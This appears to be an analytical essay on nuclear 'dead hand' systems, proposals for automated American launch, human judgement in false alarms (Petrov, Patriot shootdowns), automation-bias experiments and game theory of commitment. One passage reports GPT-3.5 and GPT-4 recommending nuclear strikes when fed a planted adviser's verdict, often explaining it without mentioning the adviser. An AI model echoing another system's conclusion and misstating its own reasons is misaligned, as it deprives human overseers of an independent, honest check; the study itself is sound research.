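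A small calculation shows when this works. A leader facing an alarm can launch immediately or wait. Let q be the leader's estimate of the chance that the attack is real, and let L be the average share of its retaliation that the country would lose by waiting through a real attack. Suppose the leader considers starting a nuclear war by mistake exactly as bad as suffering an attack and failing to hit back at all, and counts either as a loss of 1. The average loss is then 1 − q from launching immediately and q × L from waiting, so the leader should wait as long as q is below 1/(1 + L).

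The backup reduces L by making it less likely that the leader's death would prevent the order to retaliate. In the table below, it cuts that chance from 80 per cent to 10 per cent. The table's figures are invented, except for the 15 per cent, which comes from a Soviet estimate of the share of mobile missile launchers that would survive an attack.

| Weapons that survive | Backup | L | Leader launches if the alarm seems at least this likely to be real |
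|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 0.80 | 56% |
| All | Yes | 0.10 | 91% |
| 15% | No | 0.97 | 51% |
| 15% | Yes | 0.865 | 54% |

If the weapons can survive an attack, a leader who is 70 per cent sure that the attack is real will launch if there is no backup, but wait if there is one. If the attack would destroy most of the weapons, and the leader minds losing them, the backup makes almost no difference. According to an analysis published by IEER, an American research institute, simulations of a nuclear attack showed that a country's leaders would be forced into a decision in order to avoid losing their offensive weapons.

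Podvig thinks that Soviet planners minded much less. They aimed to guarantee retaliation against a fairly small set of targets, and according to the document with the 15 per cent estimate, the surviving mobile launchers could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A leader who thought 80 targets were enough would lose very little by waiting, even though most of the launchers would be destroyed. The Soviet Union also spent heavily in the 1980s on hardening its forces, so that missiles could launch even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos.

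Blair and Podvig disagree about whether Soviet leaders really became more patient. Blair writes that the Soviet Union built the dead hand and also copied the American policy of launch on warning, which he calls accident-prone. If he is right, the dead hand was supposed to remove the temptation to launch on warning but did not. Podvig writes that a commission considered launch on warning in the late 1960s, but the government chose to absorb an attack before retaliating. Launch on warning remained technically possible, but the procedure called for the General Staff to wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders gave a launch order.

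Podvig's account fits the location of Soviet radars, which stood on or near Soviet territory and could not detect incoming missiles early enough to leave much time for a decision. Satellites did not help much. A procedure that depended on a correct decision in those few minutes would have been a poor one. But his account also makes it hard to credit Perimeter for Soviet restraint, because the government had already chosen not to retaliate on warning alone years before the system entered service. Perimeter made that policy easier to accept. Russia's published doctrine has since moved in the other direction. The 2020 version allows nuclear use on reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 amendment extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording may be meant to keep attackers uncertain, and that the underlying procedures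 have probably not changed much.

The reassurance also depends on someone switching the system on in time. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, notes that a surprise strike would remove any chance to raise the forces' readiness. If the first warhead hit Moscow before the leaders had sent the preliminary command, the reserve post would have no authority to launch. Leaders therefore still have to decide quickly whether to send that command. Sending it by mistake is much safer than ordering a launch by mistake, because no explosions follow a false alarm and so the remaining conditions for a launch are not met.

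Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate against one missile, or even one detonation, on the assumption that it was an accident. If that one detonation had been in Moscow and had killed them while the system was on, the officers in the bunker would have had to decide whether it was an accident, with far less information. A fully automatic system would have launched without that judgement.

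### A dead hand for the United States

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that the United States may need an automated system. They were more concerned that a president would have no time to respond than that the president would be killed. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, and missiles later cut this to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin quoted a RAND engineer who said that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. They also worried that stealthy cruise missiles could destroy parts of the command system before anyone noticed them.

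Lowther and McGiffin first consider three other options. The United States could build forces that are better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It could plan to strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming. Or it could put its own fast weapons near its adversaries' borders, so that they face the same time pressure and agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin find drawbacks in all three and offer AI as a fourth option. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The software would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. They say this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

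Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin would presumably say that the president keeps control by choosing the responses. Five years later, they described this division of labour more fully in their War on the Rocks article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. Soon after an election, the president would work through a wide range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the analysis of warning data and show the president which of these responses best fits the attack. In automatic mode, it would detect the incoming weapons, find the closest scenario and authorize the response itself. A president in a crisis could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary so.

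The manual mode has much to recommend it. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in the regular command exercises, so a president might first face the decision during a real attack. Working through the decision in peacetime seems sensible whether or not software is involved.

The argument that a dead hand lets leaders wait does not apply to the automatic mode of the proposed American system. As Yarynich and Podvig describe it, Perimeter can act only after a nuclear explosion and the loss of the leadership. The American system would respond when its sensors detected incoming weapons, which is launch on warning without a person. Lowther and McGiffin could fix this by making the automatic mode wait for detonations and a dead command link, but the system would then do nothing about the shortage of time that led them to propose it. The announced switch to automatic also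 closely resembles the mode that Soviet officials discussed in the 1980s and did not adopt.

Lowther and McGiffin provide a safeguard against false alarms. Several algorithms of different design would examine the same question, and an assessment would go forward only if they all agreed. If they disagreed, a human would step in. This is better than trusting one program, but, as with paired sensors, agreement means little if the errors have a common cause. The safeguard also relies on a person being available, with time to think, in circumstances where the case for automation assumes nobody is.

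However many scenarios the president has studied, an attack may resemble none of them, and software told to find the closest match will still choose one. A president could instead decide that none of the prepared responses was right. Lowther and McGiffin accept that readers may find it implausible that a president would choose nuclear responses in advance, and reply that nobody has tried it.

### Submarines, sealed letters and other replies

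O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, answered the first article within a month. He rejected letting AI launch anything but welcomed it as a help to intelligence analysts, who collect far more than they can read. Before the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, the CIA had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship loading at a naval base known for storing nuclear warheads and then unloading in Cuba, but its analysts did not make the connection until January 1963.

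O'Brien mainly argues that the new Russian weapons change much less than Lowther and McGiffin think. Hypersonic glide vehicles, which launch on a missile and then glide to the target, are hard to intercept, but over long distances they are slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile and so give more warning. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo could devastate a port but could not reach the bomber and missile command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they have been one for decades. O'Brien argues that most of these weapons make sense as ways to get past American missile defences, which is how Putin has described them.

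O'Brien also doubts that a machine would receive reliable data. An adversary has good reason to feed false data to American sensors before a crisis and to destroy the sensors and communication networks once fighting starts. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the computer that plays Go better than any human, but O'Brien replies that both players in Go can see every stone. A system that ignored doubtful data to avoid mistakes might also ignore a real attack.

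The United States always has missile submarines at sea, which removes much of the pressure to launch within minutes. But they do not fully address the fear of decapitation, because a submarine may survive for weeks with nobody left to give it an order. To retaliate, the crew needs either an order from a survivor with a working radio or instructions it received beforehand.

O'Brien suggests cheap ways of keeping someone alive, such as mobile command posts, spare communication links, and restoring the ability to refuel the president's aircraft in flight. Predelegation provides a backup if these fail, and the officer in charge can still look at the evidence and decide that there has been no attack. But it also means that more people can start a nuclear war, including by mistakenly concluding that the conditions for retaliation have been met. A semi-automatic system like Perimeter limits this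 danger by giving its crew authority only when sensors and dead communication lines indicate that the conditions are met.

O'Brien's remaining suggestion is the British practice of writing letters of last resort. Each new prime minister writes by hand to the commander of each missile submarine, saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay sealed in safes on board, and their contents are secret. The prime minister might order retaliation, forbid it, or leave it to the commander's judgement.

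Like the presidential conference that Lowther and McGiffin propose, the letter records a leader's choice in advance. But a commander at sea does not need to act within minutes and can spend days trying to find out whether Britain still has a government. Because the letter is also secret, a prime minister who privately thinks that retaliation would be pointless can write "do not fire" and still deter an attack, since the attacker cannot rule out that the letter orders retaliation. In the worked example, the attacker would strike only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that the letter does not.

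Lowther and McGiffin had anticipated part of this reply. They agreed that forces built to survive a first strike might deter one, but objected that the United States would have to accept the deaths of many Americans, and perhaps of its leaders, before responding. An automatic launch would not save those people either once enemy missiles were in the air. It might keep American missiles from being destroyed in their silos and might destroy some enemy missiles that had not yet launched. Whether that justifies removing the president from the decision depends on how badly the country needs its silo-based missiles when it also has missiles on submarines.

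### Why Russia might need one more

A dead hand is easier to justify for the Soviet Union than for the United States. Soviet leaders had no forward radars like the American ones, so they would have had less time between an alarm and the first explosion. The Soviet Union also relied heavily on land-based missiles and expected to lose most of its mobile ones. Its leaders had ruled out the American practice of giving generals broad authority in advance to use nuclear weapons, so an attacker who destroyed the central command had a better chance of preventing the surviving forces from retaliating.

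The studies that Schlosser obtained show that the United States is vulnerable to decapitation. But it has submarines that an attacker can't find, and it has in the past delegated authority to officers who could give those submarines orders. The main things it could lose in the first minutes of an attack are the people and radios that connect the president to the submarines, and it can protect or duplicate these without giving software the power to launch.

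## The case for keeping a human decision

There is wide agreement that a person should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, even among people who want the armed forces to use more AI. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how crises escalate. But he thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions are likely to outweigh the benefits. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast had talked to several former heads of Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, and said they were all adamant about keeping a human in the loop.

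### Context, and the lack of data

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) start from the observation that machines are often faster and more precise than people, who are often better at understanding the broader situation. Suppose an algorithm learns to detect when a crew is fuelling a missile. If it reports "fuelling", an analyst may look for more information. A report of "preparing to launch" is already a conclusion, and it might be wrong if the other country announced an exercise last week.

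Nobody can list in advance everything that might matter in judging an alarm, although programmers could include announced exercises in the software. A duty officer may know that technicians were working on the radar yesterday, or that the enemy's president is on a state visit. Most such facts have no bearing on a given alarm, but occasionally one of them shows whether it is real.

Machine learning, which is supposed to remove the need for a list, has few nuclear crises to learn from. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that there is also no data on fighting nuclear wars. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that a system trained on other kinds of crisis would be more likely to miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one.

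The lack of data is at least as serious a problem for testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a machine will mistake fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 for an attack, a government would need to test it on about 30,000 realistic false alarms without a single mistake. A machine with an error rate of exactly one in 10,000 would still pass that test 5 per cent of the time. Engineers can simulate 30,000 false alarms, but the simulations would include only the kinds they had thought of.

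People have no experience of nuclear war between nuclear-armed states either, and a president may never have practised the decision, so the lack of data does not show that people would do better. But a person can draw on knowledge from elsewhere, including a general sense of how governments behave and how equipment breaks. A person can also say "I don't understand this" without anyone having defined beforehand what counts as not understanding.

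### Waiting, talking and taking responsibility

The political scientist Nathan Orlando defends human judgement on different grounds in *Salvific User Error*, published in the journal *Survival* in 2026. According to a summary by the news outlet RTVI, he draws on Schelling and on Bernard Brodie, another early nuclear strategist, to argue that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess. Orlando thinks that doubt, fear and caution have helped to keep deterrence stable, even though they look like defects in a decision-maker. Advocates of a dead hand, by contrast, admire its certainty.

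A leader who waits can learn whether an alarm was false, because a false alarm produces no explosions. The leader can also telephone the other side. The call proves little by itself, since a real attacker would also claim that the launch was an accident, but it can start an exchange in which each side does something the other can check, such as recalling its bombers. An automatic system could in principle include a delay, but someone would have to set its length in advance, without knowing what the delay would be for.

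Orlando concedes that rival nuclear powers may eventually let AI make launch decisions, and that no one could be sure of enforcing a ban. But he thinks this uncertainty strengthens deterrence, because attackers are less likely to strike if they suspect that retaliation might be automatic, with no human conscience to hold it back. If he is right, that is a reason not to build an automatic system, since a state can get some of the deterrent benefit without one.

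Another common argument concerns responsibility. Shanahan holds that only human leaders should make decisions of this weight. *AI In The Line Of Fire* describes a hypothetical president whose advisory system projects the effects of a nuclear strike, although it has "no skin in the game". Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine does serious harm and nobody seems properly to blame. The programmers did not foresee the harm, the commander did not choose it, and punishing the machine would be pointless.

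This argument is weaker than it looks if responsibility means blame after the event. After a nuclear war there might be no court or electorate left to hold anyone to account. The people who built the machine and switched it on would still be responsible for what it did, and in Lowther and McGiffin's proposal the president would have chosen the responses personally. The argument is stronger if it concerns responsibility before the decision. Someone who will have to live with killing millions of people has a strong reason to make sure the attack is real, and may have been elected to make this kind of choice.

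Responsibility to superiors can make an officer less willing to dismiss a false alarm. Passing on a false warning only follows procedure, while dismissing a genuine one may leave the country defenceless. If superiors punish departures from procedure, accepting the machine's warning is the safest choice for the officer's career.

### The night of 26 September 1983

The best-known example of a person rejecting a machine's warning dates from September 1983, a tense month in the Cold War. On 1 September the Soviet military shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. NATO was about to deploy new American missiles in western Europe, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack.

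Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. His job was to watch the system and tell his superiors if it detected an attack. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the computers reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. According to Orlando, the missiles appeared to be about 20 minutes from Soviet territory.

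Petrov doubted the warning for several reasons. He had been trained to expect a massive American first strike, because it would have to destroy the Soviet missiles before they could launch, and five missiles could not do that. He also knew the satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar did not confirm the launches. This was weak evidence at first, because the radars could not see over the horizon, but it became stronger as the minutes passed.

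He decided that the alarm was false. No missiles arrived, and investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had registered on the satellites as the glow of rocket engines. The satellites' orbits had lined up unusually with the sun and the clouds. Engineers later dealt with the problem by checking the readings against a satellite in a different orbit.

Accounts differ on what Petrov told his superiors. Depp and Scharre say he reported a malfunction, Orlando says he did nothing, and Messmer says only that he did not report an attack, which fits either version. If he telephoned headquarters to report a malfunction, the people there also had to decide whether to believe him. His superiors praised him at first, but he later said they had reprimanded him for not filling in the duty log. He believed they could not reward him without embarrassing the people responsible for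 the satellites.

### What would have happened otherwise

Many accounts say Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US defence department body, says the human margin "kept 1983 from becoming the last year of recorded history". Orlando writes that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had reported an attack.

This is probably too strong. If Podvig is right about Soviet procedure, a report from Petrov might have led to a preliminary command, but the General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions, which would not have come. Meanwhile, several other people would have had a chance to notice that the warning showed only five missiles, and the radars would have kept detecting nothing.

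But a written procedure is a poor guide to what frightened people will do. Blair has said that the Soviet system was geared to retaliate very quickly and that Petrov's false alarm was the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. An alert could also have caused trouble without a launch order, for instance if American intelligence had noticed Soviet forces preparing and American forces had responded. If Petrov had reported an attack, someone else would most likely have found the mistake. But nobody can say how likely, and if a report carried even a 5 per cent chance of war, his decision was one of the most valuable anyone has made.

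The incident is evidence against automatic systems that launch whenever satellites report missiles, because such a system would have started a war that night. It is not evidence against systems like Perimeter, which entered service later. Even a fully automatic version of Perimeter would have detected no explosions and so would not have launched.

### Could a rule have done what Petrov did?

A supporter of automation could reply that Petrov's reasoning was simple enough to program. The designers could have set the computer to ignore attacks of fewer than 50 missiles, or to wait for radar confirmation.

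Some invented figures show how much the number of missiles affected the odds that the alarm was real. Suppose that a real attack and a false alarm are equally likely, so that an alarm on its own means a 50 per cent chance of attack. Suppose also that one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, but that half of all false alarms would show so few. An alarm showing five missiles is then 50 times as likely to be false as real, and the chance of a real attack falls to about 2 per cent, which a computer can calculate at least as well as an officer can.

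However, a rule for ignoring small attacks is easy to think of after the event. Before September 1983 the designers had evidently not thought of sunlight on clouds in quite that alignment. Petrov did not need to think of it either, because he only had to see that the report made little sense as an attack. An enemy can also exploit a fixed rule. If it learns that a country's machine ignores attacks of fewer than 50 missiles, it can send 49. Petrov's assumption that a real attack would be large had the same weakness, since a strike aimed at the leadership might use only a few missiles, but an enemy could not know in advance what he would assume.

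The case is also weak evidence of how often people catch errors. Petrov is famous because he was right, and there are few comparable cases (in one, a radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a missile attack). If people had faced five serious false alarms and rejected all five, that would be some evidence of reliability, but people who failed 45 per cent of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of doing the same. The human record is too short to prove reliability, and the machine's would be too.

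### The Patriot shootdowns

People have failed to catch errors in automated weapons that armed forces use much more often. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses radar to find and track targets, a computer to identify them and missiles to shoot them down. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing its two crew members, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

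Depp and Scharre emphasize that humans were in the loop both times. They blame a complex mix of human and technical failures that left the operators without a full understanding of the system or effective control over it.

The British defence ministry's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and so as a threat to the battery itself. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly did not answer the battery's signal. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about what else was in the sky. They had about a minute to decide, and their instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry noted that their training had not focused on recognizing false alarms. If they had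 waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Petrov had more time, a reason to distrust his equipment, and evidence that did not come from the satellites. The Patriot crew had little of any of these, and waiting could have killed them if the attack had been real.

### Experiments on automation bias

The most direct test of how people would behave in Petrov's position is an experiment from an undergraduate thesis. In it, 113 people each faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they saw 25 early-warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch nuclear weapons and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

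One group had only the indicators. The other two also had risk assessments that they believed came from an AI trained on military data, although the researcher had written them. In the four practice crises, one of these groups received only reasonable assessments, and the other received one with an obvious mistake. In the fifth crisis the indicators did not look especially alarming, but the assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a strike.

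| Group | Launched a first strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI adviser | 8.8% |
| AI adviser that had made no mistakes | 31.4% |
| AI adviser that had made one obvious mistake | 9.1% |

With a sample of this size, the percentages represent about 11 people launching in the group with the reliable adviser and three or four in each of the others. Most participants said they had no relevant expertise, and they knew that nobody would die. They were also deciding whether to attack first based on a forecast, whereas Petrov was deciding whether missiles were already in the air. Because no group received the same bad advice from a human, the experiment cannot show whether people deferred to the machine specifically or would have deferred to anyone who sounded competent.

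It is unclear whether real officers would trust the system more or less than the participants did. They would take the decision far more seriously, and senior officials may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But officers would also be under far greater stress, and might have worked with the system for years without seeing it fail, whereas the participants had used theirs four times.

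The student also gave the same task to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, running each ten times per condition. Without an adviser, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With the reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Five of GPT-3.5's nine explanations did not mention the adviser and described the indicators themselves as dangerous. Both models are now old, but the result is a warning against replacing the human check with a second AI. If the second AI is given the first one's conclusion, it may simply repeat it.

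*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a larger study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, suggests that how much people know about AI affects how much they trust it. In their experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with the help of advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. An officer given a short briefing on a new system might therefore trust it more than one given no briefing.

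Horowitz (2026) thinks automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. This seems plausible for software that people use every day and often see fail. But nuclear warning software may go for years without a serious alarm, so its operators will mostly learn that it works.

### A check is not necessarily a good check

A person who can refuse adds a check, almost by definition, and even in the group that trusted its adviser most, more than two-thirds of the participants refused to launch. But neither Petrov's case nor the experiments can establish that this check is reliable, and the Patriot cases show that it can fail completely.

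How well human control works depends partly on how much time people have. Depp and Scharre argue that nobody can watch a machine passively for hours, then spot that something is wrong and take over. They cite crashes of highly automated airliners. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic, and the pilots had to take over with confusing instrument readings. They stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the sea. In 2018 and 2019, the crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had to fight software that was pushing the nose down because of a faulty sensor. In all three cases the pilots had to work out what the automation was doing, or had stopped doing, before the aircraft crashed, so too much trust in the automation does not fully explain what happened.

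Messmer and Hays both think AI could give leaders more time, but a government can also use faster warning to launch sooner. The Irregular Warfare Center says that nuclear-armed states are designing their new systems to shorten the time between detection and decision.

The person also needs evidence that does not come from the machine. Someone who sees only "67 per cent, recommend strike" has nothing to compare it with and can do little except accept it or guess. Depp and Scharre ask whether operators should have access to the raw data as well as the algorithm's conclusion. Access alone is not enough, since participants in the experiment could read all 25 indicators and many still followed the adviser, and in a real crisis there could be thousands of indicators. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm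 decision-makers with information. NTI (2025), an American nuclear security organization, also warns that AI could make the information less trustworthy, and says that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient. A separate radar that reports by a separate route to a person who has not seen the software's verdict would be a better check than another screen of the same data.

Training is the easiest of the three to improve. In the experiment, a single obvious mistake by the adviser during practice brought the launch rate back to about 9 per cent. Armed forces could include false alarms in their exercises and show operators how their own system fails. Overdoing this could teach operators to dismiss every alarm, which would make them no better as a check than operators who believe every alarm. The experiment does not show whether people who had seen the adviser fail would also have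 ignored it when it was right, because it tested them only with bad advice in the final crisis.

### The nominal human

A government can keep a person in the launch decision yet remove most of the benefit of having one there. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* describes leaders with little time choosing from a menu of countermoves that algorithms have drawn up. Messmer mentions reports from Israel that the operators of Lavender, a system for identifying human targets, did not have enough time to verify its recommendations. The same could happen to nuclear decisions even if nobody builds a nuclear AI. Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is giving AI in nuclear operations a lower priority than uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. But a president also relies on intelligence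 analysis when deciding about nuclear weapons, so AI could still influence the decision.

Such an arrangement may or may not be worse than having no person at all, depending on how others act because the person is there. Suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm every ten years. The next table uses rounded approval rates from the experiment. These are only an illustration, since the experiment did not measure how officers respond to warnings of a missile attack.

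| Arrangement | False alarms per decade | Share the person approves | Mistaken launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No person | 1 | – | One in 10 years |
| Attentive person | 1 | 9% | One in about 110 years |
| Person who trusts the machine | 1 | 31% | One in about 32 years |
| Person who trusts the machine, more sensitive alarm | 3 | 31% | One in about 11 years |

Even a person who trusts the machine cuts mistaken launches by more than two-thirds. In the last row, the engineers have made the alarm more sensitive because they assume that someone will weed out the mistakes, while the operator assumes that the engineers have already done so. Almost all the benefit of having a person then disappears. If the alarm were four times as sensitive as in the first row, mistaken launches would be more frequent than with the first row's alarm and no person.

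Such an arrangement could also lose the credibility that automation was meant to provide. An adversary who sees a human in the chain may still hope the person will hold back after a real attack, as the defender does in the two-move game. The enemy would then doubt the country's threat, and the country's own officers would seldom catch the warning system's mistakes. To avoid this, designers would have to set the alarm as cautiously as if nobody would check it, and train the person as if the alarm were often wrong.

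## Whether an adversary can tell that the machine is in charge

In the two-move game, the attacker held back because it knew that the defender had switched on a machine nobody could stop. A real attacker would have to be convinced that the machine exists, that it is switched on, and that nobody can cancel it. The defender's word is poor evidence for this, because the defender would most like to keep a secret override while everyone believes that nobody can stop the machine. The threat would then deter attacks, and a false alarm would do no harm.

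Suppose an unstoppable machine lowers its owner's payoff by 1 because of the risk of false alarms. The other payoffs come from the two-move game, in which a human defender never retaliates.

| | Attacker holds back | Attacker attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unstoppable machine | Defender −1, attacker 0 | Defender −71, attacker −100 |
| No machine, or a secret override | Defender 0, attacker 0 | Defender −20, attacker +10 |

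If the attacker can see whether the defender has the machine, the defender should have it, because the attacker then holds back and the defender loses 1 instead of 20. But if the attacker can't see, the defender is better off without the machine (the bottom row) whatever the attacker does. It loses 0 instead of 1 if the attacker holds back, and 20 instead of 71 if the attacker attacks. The attacker can work this out, so it assumes there is no machine and attacks.

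### Contracts that a rival can read

Economists have studied the same problem in companies, where an owner hands decisions to a manager. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, modelled two competing firms whose owners first choose how to pay their managers. The managers then learn each other's contracts and decide how much to produce.

Suppose the market price is 160 minus the firms' total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. If both managers maximize profit, each firm makes 40 units and earns 1,600. Now suppose one owner pays her manager based on a mix of one-quarter profit and three-quarters sales revenue. He behaves as if a unit cost only 10, so he produces more. The rival manager knows this and cuts back to 30 units to keep the price from falling further. The first firm makes 60 units and earns 1,800, and its rival earns 900.

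The owner cares only about profit, but she makes more of it by employing someone who cares about something else. A government that hands retaliation to a computer hopes for a similar advantage. (If both owners offer this contract, their managers produce too much, and each firm earns only 1,000.)

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed in *Observable Contracts* that when everyone knows the contracts, delegates can bring about any Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Peace is such an outcome in the two-move game.

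Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts. They defend this by pointing out that firms seldom change these contracts, and that managers would learn a rival's incentives by competing repeatedly. That is reasonable for firms, but a country can't learn how its enemy's retaliation system works through repeated attacks.

### Contracts that nobody else can see

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a secret contract can commit anyone. He concluded that it cannot if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of managing the agent and that owner and agent have the same preferences about income and effort. The outcomes are then the same as if the owner had never hired an agent. The attacker who can't see which row it is in reasons in much the same way.

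But Katz adds that these conditions usually fail. A contract term that an owner writes to solve an ordinary problem, such as how to share risk with the agent, may commit the agent as a side effect. Governments may likewise want an automatic system for reasons other than deterrence. Suppose the machine adds 1 to the defender's payoff instead of subtracting 1, because it lets frightened leaders wait during an alarm. If the attacker expects the machine, it holds back, and if it holds back, the defender prefers to have the machine. A machine the attacker cannot see can then deter it. The outcome with no machine and an attack is also stable, so the attacker still has to guess whether there is a machine, and it will guess better if it knows what the defender fears.

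Sometimes an outsider can see that an owner has hired an agent but can't see the terms of the contract. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, give the example of a man who proposes how to divide $6 with a woman. He can offer her $1 and keep $5, or offer her $5 and keep $1. If she refuses, neither gets anything. She would accept $1, so that is what he offers. Now suppose that she can first hire an agent to answer for her. A tough contract pays the agent only for refusing $1 or accepting $5, while a weak one pays him for accepting either offer. The man can see that she has hired an agent but not which contract she chose. Koçkesen and Ok argue that he should assume it is tough, because she would have no reason to pay an agent to accept $1 when she could accept it herself. So he offers $5, and she gains as long as the agent costs her less than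 $4.

By the same reasoning, an adversary that noticed expensive bunkers, sensors and command rockets might conclude that they were there to guarantee retaliation. But this equipment would also be useful to a government that kept the decision in human hands, which weakens the inference. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that nobody renegotiates the contract once the game has begun. If the man offered $1 anyway, the woman would want to telephone her agent and tell him to take it. A secret override would similarly let a government call off retaliation after an attack.

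### A small chance of misreading

Intelligence services usually have incomplete evidence, and they know it may be wrong. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of error can eliminate the advantage of moving first.

To see why, suppose again that the machine costs its owner 1, and that the attacker's spies correctly report whether it exists 99 times in 100. The two sides cannot settle into a pattern in which the defender always has the machine and the attacker always holds back. An attacker who was sure of the machine would treat a report of "no machine" as a mistake and hold back anyway, so the defender could dismantle the machine and save 1. If each side has to settle on a single course of action, the only stable pattern is that the defender has no machine and the attacker ignores its spies and attacks. Better spies would not change this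 unless they were perfect.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on the restriction to "pure" strategies, in which nobody chooses at random. If the players can randomize, Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, which is close to the one with perfect observation when the chance of error is small. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player would gain by departing alone.) The nuclear example has one too:

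| Accuracy of the spies | How often the defender has the machine | How often the attacker attacks after a report of "no machine" |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 5% |
| 99% | 91% | 5% |
| 90% | 47% | 9% |
| Below about 79% | Never | Always |

In the top three rows, the attacker always holds back after a report of a machine. After a report of "no machine", the chance that it faces a machine is exactly one in 11, so it is indifferent between attacking and holding back. It then attacks just often enough to make the defender indifferent between having the machine and going without. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of Bagwell's own example and found a similar cut-off, at an accuracy of 75 per cent.

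The percentages can also be read as the attacker's beliefs about whether the defender will build a doomsday machine. This makes the reply more realistic than it first looks, since no government would make that decision at random. Bagwell's attacker has to be so sure of the defender's plans that no report can change its mind, and few intelligence services are that sure.

Even so, the reply does not fully restore the value of commitment. The equilibrium in which the defender never has the machine still exists, and something has to lead the players to the better one. If spies are right 99 per cent of the time, the attacker still attacks a real machine about once in 2,100 plays of the game, because it received a wrong report and took a chance. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2023) has a similar result, in which people must sometimes reject offers that they observe imperfectly, even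 if each side knows exactly what the other wants.

A cost of observing a commitment can undermine it as much as errors in observation can. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that if observing the leader's move costs the follower even a little, the payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the move were invisible. An attacker who is sure what it will find won't bear the cost of looking, and if the defender knows this, it has no reason to build the machine. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value when the players are not perfectly rational.

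Real players do seem less than perfectly rational in this way. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on 142 people in Berlin. A first mover chose whether to commit, and a second mover then received a signal that was correct 100, 99 or 90 per cent of the time. Players met a new opponent in every round and found out afterwards what the opponent had really done.

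| Signal | First movers who committed in the first round | In the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% correct | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90% correct | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90% correct, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

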